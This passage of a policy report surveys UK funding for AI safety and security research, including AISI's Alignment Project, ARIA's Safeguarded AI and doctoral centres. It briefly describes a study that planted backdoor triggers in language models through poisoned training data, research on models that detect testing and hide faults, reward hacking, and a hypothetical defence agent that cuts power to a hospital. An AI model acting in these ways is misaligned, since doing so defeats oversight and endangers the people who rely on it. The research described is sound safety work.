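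Ten students cost little relative to this budget. The company FLock.io funds a similar Oxford scholarship in the security of AI systems, which pays at least £20,780 a year for three and a half years (University of Oxford's *FLock.io Oxford DPhil in Computer Science Scholarship*). At that rate, ten students' living costs would be about £730,000, or 9 per cent of £8.22 million, excluding fees.

Queen's University Belfast joined LASR with a background in cyber security. According to Plexal's *LASR work commences*, the university's researchers were trying to stop attackers from disguising malicious software so that AI detectors miss it. They were also applying formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) to groups of AI models in self-driving vehicles. The Turing's task was to find weaknesses in AI models, detect interference with them and design safeguards against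 malicious use. The institute also commissions research from other universities for LASR.

LASR was still issuing calls in 2026, including one on supply chains that closed on 16 July. It later had no doctoral places on offer.

### Protecting AI and defending with it

LASR describes its subject as threats "to and from AI", which covers both attacks on AI systems and attackers who use AI. ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* also quotes McFadden as saying at the launch that AI could make "better cyber defence tools" and help intelligence agencies produce more useful intelligence. "AI security" can therefore mean protecting AI systems from attackers or using AI to defend the country. A safety researcher can have good reasons to want the first kind of work and refuse the second.

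*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) is an example of research on protecting AI. Researchers from Oxford, Anthropic, AISI and the Turing added malicious documents to the text they used to train language models. The documents gave each model a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody types a particular trigger.

About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and also in one with 13 billion, which had trained on over 20 times as much data. Security researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of a model's training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. In the main experiments the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. An attacker who wanted a hospital's assistant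 to mark certain patients as less urgent might need many more documents, or might fail.

An alignment researcher could easily work on this problem. Somebody who worries that a model will behave well only during tests needs methods for finding behaviour that ordinary tests miss. With a planted backdoor, the researcher knows what is hidden and can check whether a method finds it. The work gives the funder a way to detect sabotage and lets the researcher practise for a model that has learned to deceive without anybody planting a backdoor. The practice is imperfect, because such a model may not have a neat trigger.

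Using AI for defence raises its own alignment problems. Suppose the Turing builds an AI agent to guard an electricity network and trains it to remove intruders as quickly as possible. The agent might learn that the quickest way is to disconnect everything, including a hospital. A researcher who studies human oversight could work out which actions the agent may take without human approval and test whether it stays within those limits.

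The following table gives illustrations of how other specialists might fit in.

| Research interest | Protecting AI from attackers | Using AI in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | Finding signs of tampering | Showing an analyst why a system raised an alarm |
| Control of AI agents | Stopping a hijacked agent from leaking patients' records | Keeping a cyber defence agent within its orders |
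| Formal verification | Proving that a vehicle resists some kinds of false input | Proving that a drone cannot leave a permitted area |
| Fairness | Little, unless attackers exploit a bias | Checking whether a threat detector wrongly flags one group more often |
| AI's effects on jobs | None | None |

Some university groups already work on both safety and security. University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects* offers students work on two ordinary safety subjects, the limits of interpretability and hidden collusion between AI agents. It also offers work on cyber agents for "both offensive and defensive settings" that remain "stealthy, robust, and aligned", which would mainly reassure the people operating them.

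### Focus and independence

Part of the case for changing the Turing was its record. Researchers and former staff had complained that it had little effect on British AI and had not prepared the government for major advances. It also spread its money across many projects. Split among just the 78 projects it later dropped, its £20 million a year from UKRI would have given each about £256,000 a year, before paying for the building or managers.

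Kyle wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Defence work and the guidance for public bodies both meet that test. A national institute can employ people with security clearance and work with GCHQ on real attacks, which few computer science departments can do. Companies selling AI to hospitals have little reason to write a frank guide for buyers, and a lone professor would struggle to get hospitals to adopt one. Kyle's test is therefore a reason to have fewer projects, but not a reason to focus them on defence.

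The 2024 reviewers had seen the same weaknesses and still backed three areas of research. The 2026 panel preferred a single mission built around security. This gives Kyle's choice some independent support, though it came nine months after his decision.

Critics argued that the change would damage Britain's hopes of becoming an AI power, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Another objection concerns independence. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, as The Stack reported, and he had no direct power over its programme because EPSRC held the grant, but he still got most of what he wanted. Academics there now know that a minister can redirect their institute by letter, which may discourage them from publishing a study that embarrasses one. Defence work adds to the problem because some of its results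 will be secret.

The institute's reliance on its funders meant it was never as independent as its charitable status suggested, so the loss of public-interest work is more serious than the loss of independence. When a peer asked how ministers would protect its non-defence AI research, Baroness Lloyd replied in November 2025 that the reforms would "build on the institute’s existing strengths" (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). UKRI's two main responsible AI programmes are also due to end in 2027–28, so researchers who study how hospitals and councils use AI could lose their other main source of support soon after losing the institute's.

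Alignment researchers have lost less, because the institute had never been their main base. Williamson says he has seen no convincing evidence for the industry's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But he also says Britain should not depend solely on systems "we can’t inspect or control". A team that wants Turing money to study deceptive models would do well to begin its proposal with that concern.

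## How did alignment research gain public money after the rename?

AISI launched the Alignment Project to fund alignment research on 30 July 2025, five and a half months after Kyle took "Safety" out of the institute's name. The project started with over £15 million, more than AISI's two earlier grant competitions had offered combined, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. British taxpayers are paying only part of this, and researchers almost anywhere in the world could apply.

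### Who is paying

AISI runs the project for a coalition of governments, companies and charities that fund grants through a shared competition. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the founding members. Six more joined in February 2026, along with £12 million in new funding, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The table shows all sixteen members and the contributions that they or AISI announced.

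| Type of backer | Members | Announced contribution |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA | No separate figures |
| Other countries' bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute | Canada: C$1 million; Australia: no figure |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI: £5.6 million; AWS: up to £5 million in computing credits; others: no figure |
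| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | No separate figures |

The British public share is therefore at most about £21 million, which is what remains of the £27 million after subtracting OpenAI's money and Canada's (a little over £0.5 million). The exact figure is not known. AISI, UKRI and ARIA could have paid the full £21 million only if the other ten backers had contributed nothing to the total, which is very unlikely. But some backers' support may not count towards the £27 million, since AWS is giving computing time and the investors may buy shares in companies.

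UKRI is a member of the partnership even though its own AI strategy has no alignment programme. Charlotte Deane of EPSRC said at the launch that it would connect basic research with "the practical challenges of AI alignment", but she did not say how much UKRI was paying.

Even the first £15 million was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was the field's largest charitable funder, and also Transformer's main one.

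OpenAI's contribution creates a possible conflict of interest, because AISI tests OpenAI's models and now distributes the company's money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant would not influence the selection process, but would pay for more projects that reviewers had already approved. The dates support this, since AISI had asked for full applications by mid-October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects.

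However, the rules gave funders some influence. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that some funders might also score proposals using their own methods, and that any restrictions on publishing results would depend partly on the funder, which could matter to researchers whose findings reflected badly on a company's model.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

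AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was at most 7.5 per cent, slightly higher than in the systemic safety competition. AISI funded 59 per cent of the shortlisted applications.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI's research sponsors assessed. The sponsors then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets over about four weeks. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final choice. Sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged proposals they had helped to write.

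This process was more independent than the Challenge Fund's published procedure, but the independent panel saw only the 101 applications that passed screening by the AI Security Institute's own staff. The staff made about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections. They had planned to screen quickly, with expressions of interest due on 10 September and results promised a week later.

The mean grant is £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), near the middle of the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. If the total includes AWS's £5 million of credits, the mean in cash is closer to £370,000. Individual grants can be far smaller. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects would each receive C$165,000, or about £90,000, for a year, with a second year possible.

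Researchers had not received £27 million by February because AISI again pays monthly in arrears, although it said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

The terms are otherwise fairly good for universities. The grants cover all eligible costs, whereas UKRI normally pays 80 per cent, and universities keep ownership of what their researchers produce. But they can charge overheads only if these directly support the project. Because the agreement is with the university, an academic who changes jobs can't take the grant along.

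The timetable suited universities less well. AISI advised that projects it funded directly should last four to six months, and that projects funded by others could last six to 24 months. It preferred work to start about two weeks after the university signed the agreement. One applicant pointed out at AISI's webinar that this left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that applicants could include hiring time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone.

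Doctoral students could work on a project, but the money could not pay for a whole PhD, and students could lead an application only if the university employed them. A professor who already had a postdoctoral researcher could begin at once, while a new group, which might have needed the money more, would have had to spend the first months advertising for staff.

### What reached British universities?

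When ministers announced the awards, they did not say how much British universities would receive. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, they said only that the 60 projects came from eight countries, out of 42 countries that had submitted applications.

AISI and the winners' institutions have described at least ten of the projects, none led from a British university. Three are at Stanford, four are the Canadian projects that Brooks described, and one is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. Economists at Yale and MIT lead another, and the last belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. These ten are poor evidence of Britain's share, because AISI chose three of them to show the project's range and foreign institutions announced the other seven.

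At the mean grant size, British universities will receive about £2.7 million if they won one grant in ten, or £6.75 million if they won one in four. Either amount would be far more than Responsible AI UK spent on its one alignment project.

British public money is going abroad. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that DSIT would support five of its researchers full-time for two years, longer than the four to six months AISI had suggested. Canada's C$1 million contribution, by contrast, was specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR.

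There is a reasonable case for Britain funding research abroad. A method for finding deception in a model is equally useful in Britain wherever it was invented, and in a small field the best team for a question may well be in Tübingen. But a grant to Tübingen trains people in Germany. If part of the aim is to have more alignment researchers in Britain, where AISI could later hire them, the location of the research matters as well as its results.

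The German team is studying whether AI models can detect when they are being tested, because a model that can do so might hide its faults. The researchers plan to measure this ability, look for it inside the models and find ways to reduce its effect. They will release their data and code openly, so British academics can use both.

Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta is about failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant wrongly marks one urgent case in a million as routine. A test on 10,000 cases would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching the error, yet a health service that handled several million cases would probably harm somebody. Jiang wants to estimate such small probabilities with statistical methods designed for rare events, which few people have used on language models.

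### The second round

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and ministers said that applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the expected date. AISI later changed the project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer academics other grants.

AISI did not explain the change. The same web page still listed all sixteen backers.

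AISI had told unsuccessful teams that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a future round. When the summer round did not happen, the 41 shortlisted but unsuccessful teams lost more than other applicants, because they had already spent weeks improving their plans with an AISI researcher and would have been well placed to win. After the systemic safety grants, this was the second AISI scheme in two years whose promised next round did not appear. A university deciding whether to hire someone for alignment research would now be sensible to treat AISI's grants as one-off payments rather than regular income.

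### Safeguarded AI, an older programme

ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers, already had a larger programme of its own, Safeguarded AI. It gave the programme £59 million to find out whether mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is safe. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

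An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a hospital wants AI to control a pump that gives patients a powerful drug.

1. Experts write a "world model", here a set of equations for how the drug builds up in the blood, including how much patients vary.
2. They write a specification, such as that the level must stay below the toxic limit in at least 99.99 per cent of treatments.
3. An AI system designs the software for the pump and produces a "proof certificate", a mathematical argument that the software meets the specification in that world.
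4. A simple program checks the certificate.

The hospital has to trust the equations, but not the AI system that designed the software, because the checker would reject a false proof. If the equations leave out a kidney condition that makes the drug build up faster, the proof will still be correct, but the patient may get an overdose. Writing a good enough world model is hard for a pump, and much harder for an assistant that talks to patients.

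This approach suits university computer science, where researchers have spent decades on proofs about software. ARIA's *Funded projects* names at least ten theory projects led or jointly led from British universities: three at Oxford, two at University College London, one each at Edinburgh, York, Bristol and Birmingham, and one shared by Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde. ARIA lists six as active and four as closed, though the closed projects may simply have finished.

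At York, Radu Calinescu, who also leads Responsible AI UK's project on rules for robots, is building a framework for modelling systems that behave partly at random and verifying that they meet their requirements. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on formally certifying AI agents. Nine more British teams, two of them led from Oxford, joined in April 2025 to work on practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

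In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the programme's budget, before choosing a winner. The money was to go to a single organisation that would develop the machine learning, as set out in ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they prepared full proposals.

In a November 2025 interview, the programme's leaders explained why they had decided not to spend the £18 million (ARIA, 2025). They now expected companies' ordinary progress to deliver many of the abilities the money was meant to develop, so funding them separately seemed much less worthwhile. One of ARIA's managers asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call. The decision may have been unwelcome to the five teams, but spending the money on something likely to arrive anyway would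 have been worse.

ARIA decided to expand the work on theory and tools, where many of the university teams were, so some academics may gain from the cancellation. The aim has also become more practical, shifting partly from making AI safe to using AI to make other things safe. ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to model and check critical computer systems and infrastructure, and its *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first uses.

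The timing and ARIA's own explanation suggest that this was not another result of the government's turn towards security. ARIA (2026) reported in April that David Dalrymple had handed Safeguarded AI over to Nora Ammann after running it for almost three years. The work therefore began in about mid-2023, under Sunak, and Labour inherited it. ARIA attributed the later change of plan to the speed of AI progress. Labour ministers left the programme alone, which is weaker evidence of their priorities than starting a safety programme would have been.

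### Trust and loss of control

The Alignment Project is better evidence, because Labour ministers launched it. They justified it mainly on economic grounds. Kyle said in July 2025 that it would make AI "more capable of delivering the growth, better public services, and high-skilled jobs" that the government had promised. The department called a lack of trust one of the largest barriers to adopting AI and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier.

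Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the same argument the following February. "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption," he said, "and alignment research tackles this head-on." The accompanying press release mentioned new jobs and shorter waits for medical scans.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, gave a different reason at the launch. "Misaligned, highly capable systems could act in ways beyond our ability to control," he said, "with profound global implications." He thought alignment research was moving too slowly compared with AI. His statement mentioned trust only when he said he hoped AI would serve humanity in ways people could trust.

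OpenAI's third reason was that it wanted outsiders to work on different ideas in case the leading methods stopped working as models improved. Its own researchers concentrate on methods that need frontier models and a lot of computing power.

The contrast between ministers and scientists was real but incomplete. Kyle also said the work would protect the public from "the most serious risks AI could pose". Narayan was more direct in Parliament than in press releases, writing in December 2025 that possible loss of control over advanced AI "warrants close attention". In March 2026, when a parliamentarian asked how the government was preparing for that risk, Narayan cited the Alignment Project. Ministers seem to have accepted the scientists' reason for the work but preferred to publicise the other one.

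### Did the argument about trust change what AISI funded?

Few of the ten projects described above look like studies of AI products already in use, perhaps with a hospital or a bank as partner. One would expect many such studies if the projects had been chosen to increase adoption. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project, led by Benjamin Van Roy, to model mathematically how training can produce a misaligned AI system that "poses catastrophic risk". The economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. The physicist Yonatan Kahn, at Toronto, is generating artificial data from particle physics to test theories of how AI learns.

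Some of this might eventually make people trust AI more, and Jiang's work could help a hospital compare two products quite soon. But few patients will accept an AI assistant because of Kahn's particles.

AISI required projects to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or how to design systems that don't attempt them. It said it had deliberately emphasised areas that the AI safety community underrated. It organised its suggestions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most practical. Applicants had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. Actionability, which meant producing something clear and useful in the real world, came closest to the ministers' argument. AISI welcomed concrete uses in fields such as health and defence but did not require them.

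So the new justification probably had little effect on the choice of subjects. Ten projects out of 60 is a small and uneven sample, and the other 50 could include more work on everyday products. But a great many of them would have to do so to change this conclusion, because the two questions that defined the competition were about loss of control.

The argument about trust may have mattered more earlier, when the money still needed approval. A technology secretary who had promised growth could more easily defend a fund that removed a barrier to adoption than one meant to prevent a disaster most voters had never considered. This justification would have left the scientists free to choose the research, as long as ministers did not closely examine whether particle physics was helping adoption.

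## What have doctoral centres and fellowships done for AI safety research?

UKRI pays to train new researchers from the beginning. The Alignment Project could not pay for a whole PhD, and AISI's other grants were too short for this training. Since 2018 the government has put £217 million into Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs) in AI. One of the earliest, at King's College London and Imperial College London, was for safe and trusted AI. It admitted its first students in 2019, three and a half years before ministers announced the taskforce.

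### How a centre works

In its 2023 call for new AI centres, UKRI asked for five yearly intakes of at least ten students. Students would spend four years on some taught courses and an original research project. UKRI offered to pay the full cost instead of its usual 80 per cent. Each centre also needed around 20 to 40 experienced supervisors, although several universities could pool theirs. This requirement suits large fields such as health and robotics, but a department with three alignment researchers could not have run an alignment centre on its own.

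Students receive a tax-free stipend. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists the stipend at its safety centre as £20,780 a year, equivalent to a salary of about £24,000 before tax.

UKRI expected the partners of its new centres, which include IBM, AstraZeneca and Google, to contribute £110 million. Some of this was "in-kind", which could mean an engineer's time or the use of a laboratory, so not all of it is money that a university can spend. Partners sometimes pay for extra students. According to UKRI's (2023) summaries of the shortlisted bids, the farming centre led by Lincoln planned to train 60 students, with UKRI paying for 40 and industry and the universities paying for the other 20.

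Camrose told the Lords in October 2023 that the government's £117 million for the new centres would "deliver thousands more research PhDs". The number will be in the hundreds, because UKRI chose 12 centres, which at 50 students each would train 600, at a public cost of £195,000 per student. Divided among even 2,000 students, the money would come to only £58,500 each, which would not cover four years of York's stipend, let alone fees.

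### Nine years from the first decision to the last thesis

The centre at King's and Imperial shows how long this takes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The government allocates £100 million to AI doctoral centres |
| October 2019 | The first students start |
| October 2022 | The fourth intake starts, with 14 students |
| 2023 | The first student on the centre's list of graduates completes a thesis |
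| October 2023 | The fifth intake starts, with 20 students |
| 2024–2025 | Nine more students on the list complete theses |
| Autumn 2027 | The fifth intake's four years end |

The first graduate on the list was Patrick Henriksen, one of three students welcomed by SAIL, a research group at Imperial, in *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019). Henriksen's thesis on checking and repairing neural networks is the only one dated 2023 in STAI CDT's *Theses* (STAI stands for "safe and trusted AI"). The intake figures come from STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022) and *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023).

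Hogarth was struggling to hire AI researchers in 2023 while dozens of PhD students in safe AI, most of them years from finishing, were studying a few miles from Whitehall. The centre was supporting more than 60 students by the time its fifth intake arrived, according to King's College London's *Participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*.

The newer centres are on the same timetable. Their first students started in autumn 2024 and should finish in 2028, and the fifth intake should finish in about 2032. If ministers had approved another safety centre on the day they published the action plan, its first students would probably graduate around 2030.

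### The 12 centres named before Bletchley

UKRI named the new centres on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, and said the summit showed Britain's determination to lead on managing AI's risks. But the government had confirmed the £117 million in March, and UKRI's panels had drawn up the shortlist in April. That money seems to make up all but £1 million of the £118 million for AI skills that ministers mentioned in their report to Parliament on the summit.

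| Lead university and partners | Subject | Safety, trust or responsibility in the title? |
|---|---|---|
| York | Safety of autonomous systems | Yes: safety |
| Edinburgh | Language technology | Yes: responsible and trustworthy |
| Heriot-Watt, with Edinburgh | Robotics | Nearly: "dependable" |
| Northumbria | Citizen-centred AI | No |
| Bristol | Practice-oriented AI | No |
| Manchester, with Cambridge | Decision making for complex systems | No |
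| Imperial | Digital healthcare | No |
| Edinburgh | Biomedical innovation | No |
| Lincoln, with Aberdeen, Strathclyde and Queen's Belfast | Farming and food | No |
| Oxford | Environment | No |
| Southampton | Sustainability | No |
| Surrey, with Royal Holloway | Inclusion in digital media | No |

Heriot-Watt's centre belongs in the same group as York's and Edinburgh's language centre because it named "Responsible and Trustworthy AI" as the main priority in its bid, which brings the group to three of the 12 centres. UKRI also required all 12 to teach responsible innovation, so a student at Oxford who uses AI to predict floods will have spent some time on the ethics of AI.

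The three centres mean different things by safety. Heriot-Watt planned to test robots in mock living quarters to see whether they could work safely alongside people at home. Edinburgh's bid covered problems with using language models outside the laboratory, including biased data and people losing control over decisions. Its students may study systems much like frontier models, but mainly to learn how people should design and use them.

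UKRI does not seem to have marked down bids about safety. Six of the 32 shortlisted bids had safety, trust, responsibility or dependability in their titles, and three of them won. Nine of the other 26 won, or about a third. The numbers are too small to show that a safety title helped, but there is no sign that it hurt.

### What happened at King's and Imperial

King's and Imperial had applied to continue the existing safety centre as Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), but theirs was one of the three losing bids. UKRI had warned existing centres that they would compete on equal terms with new ones, and it chose York's bid for a safety centre instead. The 20 students who arrived at King's and Imperial in October 2023 were the last intake whose places the centre paid for.

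For October 2024, STAI CDT's *Apply Now* offered "at least 4" studentships "aligned" with the centre. Aligned students join its training and events but get their funding elsewhere. For example, the telecoms company BT and EPSRC shared the cost of one place. STAI CDT lists 12 students for that year, down from 20, and had no money of its own for any of them. One of the 12, Gerrit Quaremba, works on PHAWM, the lay-auditing project that Responsible AI UK supports.

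King's College London has since used the STaR-AI name for its own doctoral programme, with supervisors from computing, digital humanities and law. All the supervisors are at King's, so Imperial appears to be no longer involved.

The number of places nationally changed little. York planned to train 60 students, about as many as King's and Imperial had. The kind of safety they would study changed more.

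The older centre specialised in symbolic AI, as STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* explains. A symbolic system reasons from facts and rules that people have written down. A hospital assistant built this way might follow a rule that patients with chest pain go first, and a researcher could prove that it always did. Language models have no such list of rules to check, but by 2024 several of the centre's students were working on these models.

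The ten listed theses range from social media algorithms to how people want robots to explain themselves. Francis Rhys Ward's thesis, on deception by AI agents, is the most clearly about alignment. Ward joined in 2020, according to STAI CDT's *Student News*, two years before ChatGPT appeared and well before ministers showed any interest in the problem. Jazon Szabo's, on moral uncertainty, is also close to alignment.

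About four of the 12 students listed for 2024–25 have topics that alignment researchers would recognise as alignment. Basak Kocaoglu studies "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Nathalie Kirch and Israel Mason-Williams study how models work internally, and Omar Adalat studies how to stop a system from taking unsafe actions. Others work on predicting crime and marking students' essays. Only part of the centre's budget should count as alignment funding, but the centre gave students room to move into alignment when few other public schemes did.

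York's centre takes its approach from safety engineering. Its director, Ibrahim Habli, leads a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and others who study how to keep AI systems safe once they are in use. In their bid, they gave the example of a cancer screening service, which has to adapt to new medical knowledge and to how each region treats patients. Each change could make the service less accurate or less fair to some groups, so somebody has to show that it has not.

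Habli told the University of York (2023) that existing safety methods meant "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". This is a good argument for cancer screening, where doctors know what a missed tumour looks like and engineers can list most of the ways a scanner might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model, so it is less clear that existing methods would suit one. Still, York's students will work on systems that could hurt people now, and a few may well apply the methods to frontier models.

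### Fellowships for people outside AI

The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* records awards to two leading researchers in October 2023, probably the two Oxford fellows in the June 2023 package, and to three more a year later. These three shared £15 million. UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* lists personalised care, predicting the effects of climate change and diagnosing cancer as uses of their work. None of the three worked mainly on safety, although Subramanian Ramamoorthy of Edinburgh had already studied how to govern trustworthy autonomous systems.

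On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced the 20 new fellows and more than £39 million in funding for them. It described six of their projects, one of which was connected to AI safety. Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop "more trustworthy AI systems" that can identify extremely rare events.

The other 14 may include more safety work, but the eligibility rules make that unlikely. Seventeen of the 20 hold Pioneer fellowships, which UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)* reserves for established researchers "without a background in core artificial intelligence (AI) research". This excluded alignment specialists in computer science departments, though a philosopher or psychologist could have proposed a project on human oversight and received up to £1.75 million from UKRI over three years.

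The remaining three hold Global fellowships, which are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. A safety researcher from abroad could hold one, but UKRI requires the host organisation to have at least £25 million of active funding, which rules out most of the small non-profits where much frontier safety work takes place.

The 20 fellowships are half of the 40 that Clifford had asked for in the action plan. Few, if any, will add to the number of academics who specialise in AI safety.

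### Help with moving house

The government gave one of those small non-profits modest help through its AI Futures grants, which paid for AI researchers and engineers to move to Britain. The grants covered visas, the health surcharge for migrants, and the costs of selling a home and moving belongings. *AI Futures Grants Partners* lists 16 recipients, six of them universities: Coventry, Imperial, Queen Mary, Queen's Belfast, Oxford and Sheffield.

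Apollo Research, one of the taskforce's partners, was the recipient most clearly devoted to frontier safety. Another recipient, Atla AI, trains models to catch other models' mistakes. Most of the companies worked on unrelated problems, such as choosing sites for electric car chargers.

ITPro's *£118 million training package to 'future-proof' UK's AI skills* mentions an existing £1 million package for AI researchers moving to Britain. If this was the AI Futures scheme, as seems likely, the average recipient got about £62,500, enough to move several families. Funding relocation was sensible in a field where the right person for a job often lives in California, but the grants could not pay researchers' salaries once they had arrived.

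### A hundred master's students, or four hundred?

The government announced the Spärck AI scholarships in June 2025 in response to Clifford's request for a prestigious scholarship scheme. They pay the fees and living costs of master's students at nine universities: Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial, Manchester, Newcastle, Oxford, Southampton and University College London (UCL). In the UK government's *Top talent backed with master's funding*, ministers promised £17.2 million for "at least 100" students from Britain and abroad, with the universities sharing the cost.

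The universities have described the number of Spärck AI scholars differently. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Spärck AI Scholarships* gives a target of 100 scholars over the first four years. UCL's *Spärck AI Scholarship* lists up to 100 scholars for 2026–27 alone, each with a stipend of £22,780.

UCL's version fits the £17.2 million better. Split among 100 people, the money would come to £172,000 each for a one-year degree, compared with £43,000 each for 100 scholars a year over four years. The University of Southampton's *Spärck AI scholarship programme opens for applications* (2026) also lists 11 places for the first year, and nine universities with 11 each would have 99.

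Scholars can apply for work placements at AISI, which might be a good introduction to safety research, but also at companies such as the cyber security firm Darktrace and the data company Quantexa. The scholarship does not require them to work on safety. Kyle said the scholars would "go on to highly skilled jobs" and help economic growth. The first scholars started in October 2026, so nobody yet knows how many will choose AISI.

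### A pay rise for some PhD students

TechExpert, another scheme that followed the action plan, may matter more for safety. It raises the stipends of 500 new PhD students by up to £10,000 a year. The University of Oxford's *Government's national skills drive increases tech-focused doctoral stipends* gives the new stipend as £31,000, roughly equal to a pre-tax salary of £38,000. York's safety centre is taking part, so a British student who starts there in 2026 will receive almost 50% more than the centre was offering in May 2025.

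If all 500 receive the full amount, the scheme will cost £5 million a year. The money comes from TechFirst, a £187 million programme that UKRI describes as strengthening the "domestic tech talent pipeline". The core of TechFirst is an undergraduate scholarship scheme.

TechExpert improves existing doctoral places but does not create more. It could still help safety research, because some of the best candidates might otherwise take jobs in AI companies. Those companies can presumably pay more than the £31,000 stipend, but a graduate who wants to do a PhD may now be able to afford it.

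Only students who qualify for home fees, mostly those from Britain and Ireland, can receive the higher stipend. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025), written for applicants to its defence and security centre, explains that UKRI, EPSRC and DSIT set this rule and that the centre cannot afford to match the money for international students. Two students doing the same work at the same centre could therefore receive stipends £10,000 apart. When a parliamentarian asked how this would affect Britain's competitiveness in AI, Narayan replied that the scholarships "focus on domestic talent".

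The University of York told applicants that they would help to grow "national capability in AI safety". The wording probably came with the scheme and not from a new ministerial commitment, since Intelligent Earth, Oxford's environmental centre, used the same phrase ending in "AI for the Environment", and Edinburgh's centre used it with defence and security. Safety students got the rise because their centre belonged to a favoured industrial sector, and robotics and weather students got it for the same reason.

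### Where do the graduates go?

Evidence on graduates' careers is thin. The best figures come from the AI4BI CDT, a biomedical AI centre at Edinburgh funded in the same round as the safety centre at King's and Imperial. Its *Alumni Destinations* shows that by autumn 2025, 42 per cent of its graduates were in industry, 42 per cent in academia, 11 per cent in research organisations and 5 per cent in healthcare. Those percentages would fit a group of only 19 people. If so, two or three graduates choosing different careers would have changed them substantially.

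In the 2024–25 annual report of Bath's centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI (ART-AI), its director, Eamonn O'Neill, also describes graduates' careers in "both industry and academia". He does not say in his opening remarks what share went into each.

Individual students have gone from doctoral centres into safety research. Richard Willis, a student at the King's and Imperial centre, took a postdoctoral job in June 2025 on one of the 20 projects that AISI supported through its systemic safety grants. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Willis gives the example of an AI assistant booking a doctor's appointment, which could take the earliest slot for its user or leave it for somebody who may be sicker. He planned to build tests that show developers how their models handle such choices. Without the 2018 funding for doctoral training,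 the AISI-funded project might have had one fewer suitable applicant.

Mackenzie Jorgensen, who studied bias at the same centre, interned for six months at the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. After the PhD, Jorgensen joined the Alan Turing Institute to work on human oversight and AI governance, according to STAI CDT. A centre is more likely to interview graduates who stayed in its field, so these two cases don't show what most graduates did.

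### From training researchers to supplying employers?

The schemes' stated purposes suggest a gradual change.

| Scheme | Whom it pays | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral centres, 2023 | At least 600 PhD students | AI skills, and "responsible and trustworthy" adoption |
| Turing AI Fellowships, 2023–24 | Five leading AI researchers | To keep and attract research talent |
| AI Futures grants | Staff moving to 16 organisations | To bring AI researchers and engineers to Britain |
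| Spärck scholarships, 2025 | At least 100 master's students | Skilled jobs and growth |
| TechExpert, 2025 | 500 home PhD students | "National capability" in favoured industries |
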